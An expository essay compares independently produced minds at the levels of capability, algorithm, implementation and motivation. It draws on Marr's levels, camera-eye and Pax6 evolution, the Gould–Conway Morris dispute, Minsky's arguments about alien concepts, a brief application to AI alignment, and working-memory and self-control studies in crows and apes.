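# Where Independently Produced Minds Converge and Where They Diverge: Capabilities, Algorithms, Hardware and Goals

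## Four levels at which two minds can be alike

Minds that arise separately, whether they evolve in different animal lineages or are trained as computer systems, can resemble each other in what they can do, how they do it, what they are made of and what they want. They can be alike in some of these ways without being alike in the others. Two programs that sort numbers illustrate this for the first three.

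Suppose a laptop and a phone each sort the list 5, 2, 8, 1. The laptop runs mergesort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half (2, 5 and 1, 8), and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. The phone runs quicksort, which picks one item, say the 5, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then does the same with each part. Both return 1, 2, 5, 8. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives the pair as an example of different algorithms for the same job. Nobody could tell them apart from these inputs and outputs alone, but counting comparisons would help. If quicksort always divides a list at its first item, it makes 499,500 comparisons on a thousand numbers that are already in order. Mergesort needs fewer than 9,000 for any list of that length.

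The two machines match in capability, which is how well a system can perform tasks, regardless of how it does so. They differ in algorithm, the sequence of operations that turns inputs into outputs. An algorithm operates on a representation, the internal encoding of information. The two machines may share a representation, since both probably store the numbers in binary. Implementation means the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, such as the chips in these machines or the cell types and brain regions in an animal. The fourth level, motivation, means the goals a system directs its behaviour towards. It is missing from the example because a sorting program has no goals. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help to achieve something else.

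### Marr's three levels, and the one he left out

Three of these levels go back to the vision scientist David Marr, who explained them with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*. The most abstract level, which he called the computational theory, covers what the register computes and why. The register adds, and Marr explained why it adds rather than multiplies by what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing (the rule for zero). The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier (commutativity) or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately (associativity). Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price (inverses). Marr argued that these rules together determine that addition is the right operation, regardless of how the machine works.

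The second level is a representation for the input and output, and an algorithm that leads from one to the other. An example is Arabic numerals and the school method of adding the last digits first and carrying. The choice of representation affects which tasks are easy. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two. Binary does the reverse, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. The third level is the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the transistors in a cash register. Marr's other example was a tic-tac-toe machine built from a wooden construction toy, which ran the standard algorithm that cannot lose.

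These are levels of analysis, and all three describe the same device. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out that they are not levels of organisation, in which small parts make up larger wholes, because an algorithm does not contain transistors the way an organ contains cells.

Marr's second level covers both algorithm and representation, which the terms above separate, and his third level is implementation. Capability corresponds less closely to his first level. A computational theory specifies a problem, whereas an examiner observes a capability on a limited set of tasks, and a system can do well on those tasks without solving the problem in general. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on levels of analysis uses the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. One method calculates every expected value and compares them. A cruder method picks whichever option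 pays most in the most likely outcome. If the chance of dry weather is 60 per cent, a bet that pays 10 in dry weather and nothing in wet weather is worth 6 on average, while a bet that pays 8 either way is worth 8. The full calculation chooses the second bet, but the cruder method chooses the first because it pays more in dry weather. The two methods would agree on many other pairs of bets, and they would appear equally capable on a test made up of those pairs.

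Marr's scheme has no place for motivation. His wording can hide this, because he describes the top level in terms of the goal of the computation. The goal of a cash register's computation is a correct total, but only the shopkeeper wants that total, for the sake of the income. Similarly, an ambulance driver and a burglar who each need the quickest way across town face the same problem, may solve it by the same steps, and have brains of the same construction, but they want different things when they arrive. Marr's analysis could be complete for both of them and still leave out that difference.

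The confusion is easier to fall into with trained systems. The encyclopedia's entry places a learning agent's objective, such as maximising cumulative reward, at the computational level. Reward here is the quantity that the training procedure uses to adjust the system. Whether the finished system pursues reward, or something that was merely correlated with reward during training, is a separate question about motivation. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent it is, is about how motivation relates to capability.

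### The camera eye: convergence, homology and what lies between

Biologists classify similarities by their origin. Convergence is similarity that arose separately. Vertebrates and octopuses, for example, separately evolved camera eyes, which have a single chamber, a lens at the front and a cup-shaped retina at the back. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor, such as the similarity between human and trout eyes.

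To tell which of these one has, comparing the two eyes is not enough. One must also know how widely the trait occurs and what its original state was, and map the changes onto a tree of descent (Cartmill, 2017, *Convergent?*). Biologists have done this for the eye, and McCune and Schimenti (2012), in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, report that the common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no camera eye. Differences in the structure of the two eyes support this. The vertebrate retina lies back to front, so light crosses layers of nerve cells before it reaches the light-sensitive ones, while the retina of cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) lies the other way round. *Krüppel-like factor/specificity protein evolution in the Spiralia* adds that the cephalopod's light-sensitive cells connect directly to the optic lobe of the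 brain and that its lens grows in two segments.

The two are so alike largely because optics leaves an animal few ways to form a sharp image. Following the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) explain in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* that many of the shared features of lens, proportions and compartments reduce spherical aberration, a lens fault that blurs the image.

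The gene Pax6 complicates the story. It helps control eye development in both mice and fruit flies, although the fly's compound eyes look nothing like a mouse's. When experimenters switched on either the mouse or the fly version in the wrong tissue of a fly larva, extra eye units grew there, according to *Primer and interviews*, a review of the molecular basis of evolution. These were fly eye units even when the gene came from a mouse, so the gene evidently started a developmental programme that the fly already had. Such findings led some biologists to call Pax6 the master control gene for eyes and to propose that all animal eyes descend from a single original. Kozmik and Kozmikova (2024), in *Ancestral role of Pax6 in chordate brain regionalization*, trace how the field has since moved away from the master-gene idea. Pax6 is central to eye development, but it also lays out regions of the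 brain, and mouse embryos with two faulty copies have severe malformations of the brain and the organs of smell.

Work on cephalopods weakened the single-origin argument further. In *The Pax gene family*, Navet, Buresi and colleagues (2017) tracked the gene's activity throughout cuttlefish development and found it in the cornea and the tissues around the eye, but never in the retina. Their probe covered a stretch common to the gene's known variants, so they are unlikely to have missed an active form. They also list other animals whose eyes develop without the gene, including horseshoe crabs and fruit fly larvae. They allow that the older theory could still hold if another member of the gene family, which they did not track, took over an ancestral role in the retina.

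According to McCune and Schimenti, Pax6 is older than the last common ancestor of vertebrates and cephalopods, and each lineage used it independently when it evolved its own eye. The gene is therefore homologous even though the eyes are not. Biologists use the term deep homology for cases like this, where organs that arose separately share genetic machinery inherited from their common ancestor. In *Co-option of the limb patterning program in cephalopod eye development*, Neal, McCulloch and colleagues (2022) found that the cephalopod lens also develops with the help of a set of genes that lays out the limbs in other animals.

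Parallel evolution is the usual name for cases in which separate lineages reach a similar result from shared starting parts. Biologists have long disputed exactly what must be shared. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, trace the term to the late nineteenth century, when it meant similarity between close relatives. Under one later definition, evolution is parallel if both lineages started from the same ancestral trait. Under another, which goes back to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, it is parallel if the mechanisms that generate the trait are homologous. Gould's test gives no single answer for the eye, since Pax6 would count towards parallelism and the borrowed limb genes of the lens would count against it. Scossa and colleagues conclude that the cases form a continuum and use "convergent evolution" for all of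 it. That broad sense is convenient for minds too, as long as we also state what the lineages had in common at the start.

### How independent is independent?

Convergence is stronger evidence the more independent the two minds are, meaning the less they share ancestry, data, designers or starting parts that could explain their similarity. If many unconnected lineages reach the same solution, the problem itself probably favours that solution, whereas closely related lineages may reach it because of their shared ancestry. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) finds that repeated outcomes are common when the founding populations are closely related, and that different outcomes become more likely as their histories diverge. This pattern appears in comparisons of species and, more tentatively, in laboratory experiments that rerun evolution.

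No two animals are wholly independent, since all animals share ancestors and have inherited much of the same cellular machinery from them. We can still ask whether that shared inheritance bears on the trait in question. A shared method of copying DNA does little to explain why two eyes both have round lenses, but a shared gene for eye development might help explain it. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, complain that enthusiasts for convergence treat very different cases as equal in the dispute over whether evolution would end in the same place if it were replayed. They also observe that an outcome is robust or chancy only relative to a starting point. Eyes may be very likely once complex many-celled animals exist, but we can't infer from this how likely such animals were to evolve.

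Artificial systems have no biological ancestors, but the same question arises about them. Two neural networks (programs with many internal numbers that a training process adjusts) may come from rival companies and still have learned from much the same text, by much the same method, using a design from the same published research. Any of these could explain a likeness between them.

### Grain

Whether two things count as the same also depends on grain, or how finely one describes them. This is true even of algorithms. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) discusses two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. For 48 and 18, the successive remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the last one before zero, 6, is the answer. The other version subtracts the smaller number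 from the larger until the two are equal. For 48 and 18, this gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. Since division is repeated subtraction done in one go, Blass and colleagues think people can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. Written out for a very simple machine that records numbers as rows of strokes, the two versions would most naturally become identical, because the machine would have to divide by subtracting, but they differ at every step when described one level up.

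Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". The answer depends on the purpose of the comparison, and a series of tiny changes, none of which seems to matter, can turn one algorithm into a quite different one. Yanofsky, who tried to construct such a rule, calls the decision subjective. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its main title with the paper by Blass and colleagues, measures a distance between programs instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The distance is based on the chain of transformations that turns one program into the other without changing what they compute. That seems the better model for comparing minds, because it lets us say how close two methods are, and in which respects, without deciding whether they are the same.

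Geneticists face the same difficulty. In *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, Allard and Kumar distinguish convergence in a single amino acid in a protein, in a whole gene, in the regulation of genes, and in a pathway of several genes. Two species may have changes in different genes of the same pathway, so that they match at the level of the pathway but not at the level of the amino acid.

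In the philosophy of mind, multiple realisability is the claim that different physical structures can carry out the same mental capacity or process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts that Hilary Putnam introduced it to the field in 1967 to argue against the view that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Much of the argument over the claim depends on grain, meaning how finely mental and physical states are described.

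Memory is a favourite example, since people rely on the hippocampus for it and bees on structures called mushroom bodies. A critic can always reply that a bee's memory and a person's are not really the same capacity, a move called kind splitting. Mallatt and Feinberg argue against it because animals competing in the same world need memory and attention to survive, so selection requires the same mental states in them. This is a fair argument for a shared capability but a weaker one for a shared algorithm, because selection rewards an animal for remembering where the food was, whatever method it uses.

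In a well-known experiment from 2000, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could apparently still see. This looked like the same ability in a different structure. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on multiple realizability, sceptics replied that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their hearing cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. The ability was therefore not quite the same, and the structures were more alike than they had seemed. A comparison that describes abilities coarsely and brains finely will find one ability in many kinds of brain, almost regardless of the facts, while one that describes abilities finely and brains coarsely will find many abilities in one kind of brain.

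### Inference from one level to another

Anyone who claims that two minds are alike therefore has to say how independent the minds were, which level the researchers measured, what matched at that level and in how much detail, and what differed. People most often fail to ask which level was measured, because behaviour is easy to observe and it is tempting to infer the other levels from it.

Similarity at one level is evidence about another level only when some mechanism links the two. Marr described his levels as only loosely coupled, and in one of his examples wiring links implementation to algorithm. Nerve fibres are easy to grow and can run in three dimensions, so a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells. In the computers of Marr's day, the number of connections was close to the number of switching elements. Methods that do many things at once therefore suit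 brains, while methods that proceed step by step suited those computers. We can thus infer something about the method from the hardware, though not a great deal, and Marr warned against inferring much more than that from recordings of nerve cells.

The choice of algorithm also affects behaviour. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when a task becomes very hard or some of the information is missing. Quicksort, for example, can become very slow on a list that is already in order. Marr and Tomaso Poggio used such differences to test their theories of how the brain combines the images from two eyes into a sense of depth. Experiments on human perception ruled out their first algorithm and roughly supported their second, although both solved the same problem. Equal scores on ordinary tasks would not have distinguished the two, so shared errors under difficult conditions are much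 better evidence of a shared method than shared successes are.

The same test applies to motives. We can't tell from the ambulance driver's skill at finding routes whether the driver is a burglar, because that skill isn't tied to one purpose. A shared ability is a reason to expect two minds to share a final goal only where something connects the ability to the goal, such as a way of life that favours both, or training data from which a system picks up both.

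## The dispute over whether evolution would produce minds again

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that human intelligence was a fluke of evolution, while his fellow palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has argued that something very like us was almost bound to appear once life had begun. But both accepted, according to Nautilus' *If the World Began Again, Would Life as We Know It Exist?*, that separate lineages often evolve similar features and that chance events change the course of evolution. They disagreed about how repeatable particular results are, especially human intelligence. "Human intelligence" can refer to any or all of the four levels, however, and writers on both sides have used evidence about one level as if it settled the others.

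### Rewinding the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the history of life like a tape, erasing everything after some point, and letting it run again. He chose a point before a wave of extinctions among the animals of the Burgess Shale, a fossil deposit in the Canadian Rockies that is just over 500 million years old. Many of these sea creatures look like nothing alive today. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* recounts that Gould saw no sign the survivors were better built than the losers, and that he compared the extinctions to a lottery. One survivor was *Pikaia*, which Gould took to be the first known member of the group that includes the vertebrates. If bad luck had wiped it out, there might be no fish, birds or people. Wagenmakers, in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, quotes Gould's conclusion that the chance of "anything like human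 intelligence" appearing in a replay is vanishingly small.

Wagenmakers also points out that if the laws of nature fix everything that happens, a replay from an identical start must give an identical history, and human intelligence is certain to return. A replay could still turn out differently if some events are truly random, or if the starting point is changed by an amount too small for anyone to notice. Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape*, argues that Gould meant true randomness. Gould wanted to know whether *Pikaia*'s survival was itself a matter of luck, and a replay that starts with *Pikaia* already dead could not test that.

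Beatty's article of the same title in the *Journal of Philosophy* distinguishes two meanings of contingency. An outcome may be unpredictable from its starting conditions, or it may depend causally on what happened along the way. The route hardly matters for a marble at the bottom of a bowl, because it could have rolled there from many places on the rim. Gould thought human intelligence depended on the route evolution took, while Conway Morris thinks evolution could have reached it by many routes.

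The Burgess Shale argument concerns body plans, so it bears most directly on implementation. If the early vertebrates had died out, no animal would have a vertebrate brain, but some other lineage might still have come to do what vertebrates do with a different kind of nervous system. Gould needed a further premise to rule that out, and he gave one in the PBS interview *Stephen Jay Gould*. He said that intelligence has evolved in only one species in four and a half billion years, and that this species belongs to an order of fewer than 200 species, out of about a million that biologists have named. He argued that if intelligence were so useful and so easy to achieve, other lineages would have it too.

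This second premise does concern a capability, but Gould meant a narrow one, intelligence that rests on language and technology and has changed the surface of the planet. If he had counted species that can solve unfamiliar problems, he would have found more than one. A single case is also hard to interpret because, as the philosopher Rachell Powell pointed out in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, anyone who discusses the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. We would therefore see at least one case here whether the odds for each planet were one in ten or one in a billion. Seeing only one is some evidence that technological intelligence is hard to reach, but weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to reach it will always find that it is the only one.

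Gould also moved from intelligence to consciousness without noting the change. He told PBS that consciousness had arisen only in humans, and wrote in a 1994 Scientific American article that other evolutionary pathways would not have led to it. We can learn very little about how many species are conscious by counting those that build machines.

### From recurring intelligence to minds like ours

Conway Morris wrote *Life's Solution* (2003) partly to reject the conclusions Gould had drawn from Conway Morris's own research on the Burgess Shale. Michael Ruse's review sets out the book's argument. Only a small share of conceivable body designs work. Animals do not have wheels, for instance, because wheels need hard, flat ground and most natural surfaces are soft or uneven. Natural selection pushes lineages towards the designs that do work, so different lineages repeatedly evolve the same ones.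 Sabre-toothed hunters evolved among the placental mammals of North America and separately among the marsupials of South America. Conway Morris reasons that there is likewise a niche for a clever, social, cultural animal. According to Nautilus, he thinks dolphins or crows might have filled it if our ancestors had not.

Both sides of the dispute can accept the results of a long-running experiment with bacteria. As Beatty describes it, Richard Lenski and his colleagues started twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in the same conditions. The food contained citrate, which the bacteria could not use. After 30,000 generations none had evolved the ability to use it, but by generation 31,500 one population had. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw that population's ancestors and run its evolution again. The ability evolved repeatedly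 in these reruns, which suggested that earlier chance mutations had prepared this one lineage for the final step.

Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, accepts that the mutations were fortuitous but calls the result parochial, because most other micro-organisms can already use citrate. Even wild *E. coli* can do so with the help of plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. Lenski's group had asked whether a particular population would gain the ability, while Conway Morris was asking whether some microbe somewhere would. Gould's claim about *Pikaia* resembles the first question and the claim about dolphins and crows resembles the second, so he and Conway Morris could both be right. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* (2026) treats the dispute as a problem of predicting the circumstances in which evolution repeats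 itself.

As with eyes, the answer also depends on the starting point. The sabre-toothed hunters were all mammals, so their history is little evidence about a replay that begins before the success of vertebrates was predictable. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* makes the related point that lineages that reach the same nearby solution over a short period need not reach the same one over a long period.

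In a University of Cambridge article on his later book *The Runes of Evolution*, Conway Morris says that intelligent life will emerge on any planet that neither boils nor freezes, "because intelligence is convergent". Even if this happened on only one suitable planet in a hundred, he says, there would be a very large number of intelligences. He also makes the further claim that they would be "likely to be similar to us".

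The last step does not follow. The evidence that intelligence is convergent comes from animals such as octopuses and some birds, so "intelligence" here can mean only what those animals share with people, such as play and flexible problem-solving. An octopus has these abilities, but it has no language, lives mostly alone and has most of its nerve cells in its arms. It is therefore evidence that intelligence can recur in a creature very unlike us. Conway Morris could save the conclusion by defining intelligence to include language and culture, but then the octopus would no longer count as evidence. The biologist Jerry Coyne makes this objection in *Simon Conway Morris becomes a creationist* (2009), arguing that the rational human mind evolved only once and that convergence requires at least two species.

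Powell calls the underlying mistake the bundling fallacy, which is to assume that if one of an animal's traits would evolve again, the others would come with it. Powell's example is the film *Arrival*, whose aliens have bodies like those of octopuses or cuttlefish and intelligence like ours. Evolution does not guarantee that combination any more than it guarantees the combination of two legs and a large brain. Some of an animal's traits may be repeatable and others may be accidents, so one has to examine them separately.

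Although Ruse thinks Gould gave too little weight to natural selection, he doubts that the niche existed before there was an animal to fill it. He cites the geneticist Richard Lewontin's argument that organisms create niches as much as they discover them. A sabre-toothed hunter needs large prey, which exists before the hunter does, but much of what makes culture useful, such as other people to learn from and tools to improve, develops along with the cultural animal.

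Conway Morris has extended his argument for convergence to motives. The Christian Science Monitor's *Study* reports his 2011 argument that intelligent aliens would look just like us and that, given our record, we should be wary of them. Similar bodies and intelligence would not by themselves make aliens aggressive. A similar history of competing for territory and mates might, but that would need separate evidence.

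### From behaviour to the mechanism behind it

A more careful argument infers shared mechanisms from shared abilities. Mikhalevich and colleagues (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, observe that flexible behaviour and elaborate brain structures evolved together in distantly related groups that faced broadly similar demands. They suggest there may be only a few ways to build a nervous system that produces flexible behaviour. If so, flexible behaviour would be good evidence of complex cognition, and perhaps of similar cognitive mechanisms, wherever it occurs.

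The argument is only as strong as its claim that there are few ways to produce flexible behaviour. It is an empirical question whether there are few ways or many, as there are for sorting. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, expect many. They accept that behaviour converges, but expect the cognitive processes and nerve circuits to differ, because each brain evolved to steer a different body. They also note that the three lineages that separately evolved complex, centralised brains, the chordates, cephalopods and arthropods, are the ones that move in complex ways. Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, likewise tie the growth of complex brains in these lineages to a small set of pivotal traits.

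Barton and Barrett again use the octopus as their main example. The regions of its central brain that control movement lack the orderly map of the body that mammals have, and a severed arm keeps exploring in complex ways. They also cite a test in which an infant watches someone hide an object in one place and later in another. Infants who fail the test can pass it if an experimenter attaches weights to their arms or stands them up. Barton and Barrett argue that these changes should make no difference if the test measured a stable inner idea of the object. That may be too strong, since an infant could have the idea and still fail to control the reach. But the result does show that performance depends on more than the inner process the test is meant to reveal, which is a reason for caution when two very different animals pass the same test.

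*Evolution cannot explain how minds work* concludes that an evolutionary argument can suggest a hypothesis about mechanism, which researchers then have to test directly. The work on the brains of crows and apes is a test of this kind.

### Powell's division

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), Powell takes a position between Gould and Conway Morris by distinguishing complex cognition from the capacities behind cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones knew and improves on it. He argues that complex cognition evolves in a law-like way and is probably common in the universe. He considers the capacities behind cumulative culture an accident of human history and probably very rare, so the universe could contain many clever animals but hardly any civilisations.

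Both halves of Powell's thesis are about capability, but the evidence for them is unequal. Complex cognition evolved in several lineages, so Powell can compare them and ask what they had in common. There is only one example of cumulative culture on the human scale, so the claim that it is rare faces the same difficulty Gould had in reasoning from a single case.

A critical reviewer of the book also objects to the first half. The reviewer calls Powell's case a weak "how possibly" argument, meaning that it describes how humanlike cognition could arise by regular processes without showing that it does arise that way. The reviewer also says that Powell passes over contrary evidence and rival approaches at key points, and that the book is human-centred. On this reading, the thesis treats our cleverness as continuous with that of other animals but our culture as unique, which lets us keep measuring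 all life against ourselves. The complaint about evidence is more damaging, since a human-centred thesis could still be true. A claim about how common minds are in the universe needs an estimate of how often the process happens, and describing a possible route does not provide one.

Powell is more guarded in the interview with Carroll and describes the dispute as unresolved. Powell explains that natural selection is universal but has almost no content as a principle, since it does not specify which traits are fitter. Cleverness helps an animal in some environments, but in others the animal does better to stay stupid and graze on easy food. So if complex cognition recurs, it does so under particular conditions, and any estimate of how often it evolves on other planets depends on how common those conditions are.

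### Convergence without progress

Powell and Mikhalevich (2023), in *Wonderful Mind*, argue that convergence and contingency both count against the idea of evolutionary progress, especially where minds are concerned. Many readers instead take convergence to support the old picture of evolution as a climb towards humanity. Gould attacked that picture throughout his career, and told PBS that the history of life resembles a bush with no central trunk. If complex minds evolved separately on several branches of that bush, they are not unique to the line that led to us. The repeated evolution of a trait also doesn't establish a general trend towards it, as shown by sabre teeth, which evolved several times without mammals as a whole evolving towards them.

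*Consciousness at sea* describes how the belief in progress distorts research on minds by leading scientists to give more weight to features an animal shares with us by descent than to features that do the same job in a different way. Someone who ranks minds on a ladder with humans at the top will more readily accept that a chimpanzee has a mind than that an octopus does, whatever the two animals can do.

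Barton and Barrett think that convergence only partly solves the problem, because researchers look in other species for abilities from a list drawn up for humans. They remark that biologists have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but that nobody asks whether apes are wingless crows. Researchers who test many species for human abilities, and none for the abilities of an octopus arm, will find that human abilities evolved repeatedly and will miss any other convergences.

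Cartmill has the opposite worry, that researchers are too ready to find minds. He asks for proof that supposed convergent minds are both convergent and minds. On the first point, he warns that lineages can also converge by losing mental abilities. Two species that both lack an ability may seem to have kept a simple ancestral condition when their common ancestor had the ability and each lineage lost it.

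On the second point, he argues that clever behaviour is not enough, because a behavioural definition of cognition would require us to discuss the minds of plants and single-celled creatures. He defines a mind as something with mental events and consciousness. He holds that these require a large enough brain with a centralised organisation, and probably occur only in vertebrates.

If Cartmill is right, the octopus is not an example of a convergent mind, however well it solves problems. The remaining candidates, such as birds and mammals, all inherited the vertebrate brain plan, so their minds are less independent and their similarity is weaker evidence that minds would evolve again elsewhere. This conclusion depends largely on the brain requirement, which makes implementation part of the definition of a mind. Anyone who thinks a differently organised nervous system could support consciousness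 will reject that requirement and count a different number of convergent minds among the same animals. Cartmill's demand is still useful to both sides, because Gould and Conway Morris each treated evidence for intelligence as evidence for consciousness, and vice versa.

### Concepts that any mind might find

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) argued, without relying on fossil evidence, that we could talk with aliens because they would think in ways similar to ours. Unlike most arguments in this dispute, his is about representations and algorithms, that is, the concepts a mind uses and the procedures it runs on them.

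The first of Minsky's two reasons was economy. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, and so needs ways to represent things, causes and goals. In his example, a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2 to the power of 50) subsets of features, so a creature that stored whole scenes would never meet the same one twice and could learn nothing from experience. Dividing the scene into objects lets it recognise a part it has met before. He also expected aliens to break hard problems into easier ones. He pointed to the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, a 1950s theory in which a system makes progress by repeatedly replacing a difficulty with lesser ones. He admitted that he could not prove every intelligence must work this way, but he saw no other idea as powerful.

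His second reason, which he called sparseness, was that some ideas are so much simpler than the alternatives that every search will find them first. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he examined several thousand of the simplest Turing machines, imaginary computers that follow a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. Most stopped, erased their input or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one.

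Minsky held that arithmetic cannot be slightly changed, either. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 and 2 make 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and once we have corrected all the other sums, we have only given the old numbers new names. Or suppose we declare 139 and 145 to be the same number. Their difference, 6, must then be zero, so 4 plus 5 is 3, and the system is useless for counting a flock of sheep. A mind that finds something like arithmetic will therefore find either arithmetic itself or something vastly more complicated.

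This is a good argument for a shared concept of number, and it does not depend on common ancestry. It is less conclusive about how minds handle numbers, because two creatures could share arithmetic and still use representations as different as binary and Roman numerals. The experiment also measured simplicity by the number of rules in Turing's notation, and a process that is short in that notation might be long in the wiring of a brain. Minsky called his arguments very weak. He conceded that sparseness must fail at some point for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways, and that introspection is a poor guide to what is simple, since standing on two legs feels easy to us but might astonish an alien.

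He was mostly careful about motives too. He promised conversation only with aliens who were motivated to cooperate, and he allowed that highly advanced ones might care about things we could not understand. His economic argument gives every mind a way to represent goals, but those goals can be cruel as easily as kind. The exception is his list of essential ingredients, which includes self-awareness "to provide for the problem-solver's own welfare". This adds a motive to a list of methods. An animal that neglected its own welfare would leave few descendants, but a problem-solver that did not evolve by natural selection might not care about its welfare unless doing so served its other goals.

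### Carrying the argument over to AI

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, hope to learn about future systems from convergent evolution. They compare themselves to alien scientists who know nothing of Earth's physics and have only models of its animals. Sharks and dolphins have much the same shape despite descending from very different ancestors, and from enough such cases the aliens could work out a good deal about how water flows. Similarly, features that have evolved independently many times might reveal pressures that act on any intelligent system. The researchers' candidates for such features include agency, intelligence, multicellular life and, much more speculatively, sentience.

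They add that a pressure acts only on systems already within its reach. Sharks and dolphins, for example, evolved similar bodies partly because both were already vertebrates. Anyone carrying a lesson from animals to AI therefore has to say what the convergence depended on and show that the AI system meets the same condition. They point out that much existing thinking about alignment assumes convergence without doing this.

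The condition is easier to meet at some levels than at others. Evolution has searched through ways of processing information and controlling movement as well as through body shapes. A trained network, like an animal, has limited resources and a world with regularities to exploit, so Minsky's economic argument transfers fairly well and supports predictions about representations and algorithms. Animals' final goals, such as food, safety and offspring, came from selection for survival and reproduction, whereas training selects for whatever a network's designers reward. The history of animals therefore gives little reason to expect a network to have the same final goals. The case for shared instrumental goals is different because it rests on their usefulness for many final goals.

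*Evolution of Brains and Computers* takes up the writer Kevin Kelly's suggestion that AI will produce "artificial aliens", minds with some traits like ours and others far outside anything evolution has made. It proposes studying these synthetic minds because behaviour leaves few fossils. Gould complained to PBS that all life on Earth appears to come from one origin and so amounts to a single experiment. Synthetic minds might help with this problem too, but how much depends on how independent they are. A network trained on human writing may reason like a person because it learned from people, which is closer to inheritance than to convergence. A network that learns arithmetic only from sums and their answers would be a better test of Minsky's claim.

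## Crows and apes: similar abilities from differently built brains

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and their forebrains look very different. Yet crows, ravens and jackdaws, all corvids, score about as well as monkeys and apes on several tests of memory and self-control. Researchers have also compared the brains, from the firing of single nerve cells in adults to the order in which the cells form in embryos, so there is separate evidence about capability, algorithm and implementation.

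### Three comparisons of ability

Working memory holds information for a short time while an animal uses it. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, measured it in two carrion crows with a task that other researchers had designed for monkeys. A crow saw two to five coloured squares for less than a second. After a one-second blank delay, the squares reappeared with one colour changed, and the crow could earn food by pecking that square. The birds trained for about ten months and then did an average of 681 trials a day for ten days. They chose correctly on 94 and 95 per cent of trials with two squares, 82 per cent with three, 74 and 78 per cent with four, and 56 and 57 per cent with five. Random pecking at five squares would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

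Balakhonov and Rose used these scores to estimate how many squares the crows were holding in memory. The estimate peaked at 3.1 when the screen showed four squares, which is within the range for monkeys and healthy people, and fell when there were more. The crows' accuracy, like the monkeys', depended mostly on how many squares were on the same side of the screen as the changed one. The crows were right 96 per cent of the time with one square on that side, 78 per cent with two and 58 per cent with three. Extra squares on the other side had almost no effect on the monkeys and only a small one on the crows, as if each half of the brain had its own memory store.

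This shared limitation may reflect a shared method, but the crows did better than the monkeys with few squares, and the crows' scores fell more steeply once there were too many. Balakhonov and Rose could not tell whether this came from a different mechanism or just a change in motivation. The monkeys also answered with a single eye movement, while the crows could look over the squares before pecking. Such details matter because published estimates for rhesus monkeys range from two to four items, depending on the test.

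The second comparison concerns motor self-regulation, the ability to hold back an unhelpful movement. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube through its open ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails the trial if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the wall. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave 5 ravens, 10 New Caledonian crows and 10 jackdaws ten trials each. They compared the results with ape scores from an earlier study of 36 species by MacLean and colleagues.

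| Species | Correct trials (%) | Brain volume (cubic cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | 100 | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97 | 5.2 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92 | 7.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 368 |
| Orangutan | 99.1 | 377 |
| Bonobo | 95 | 341 |
| Gorilla | 94.4 | 490 |

MacLean's group found that absolute brain size was the best predictor of success across the species it tested, most of which were primates. The corvid results show that this does not hold across birds and mammals together. The scores are weaker evidence of whether ravens and chimpanzees are equally good at restraining themselves, because a test can't reveal a difference between two species that both get everything right.

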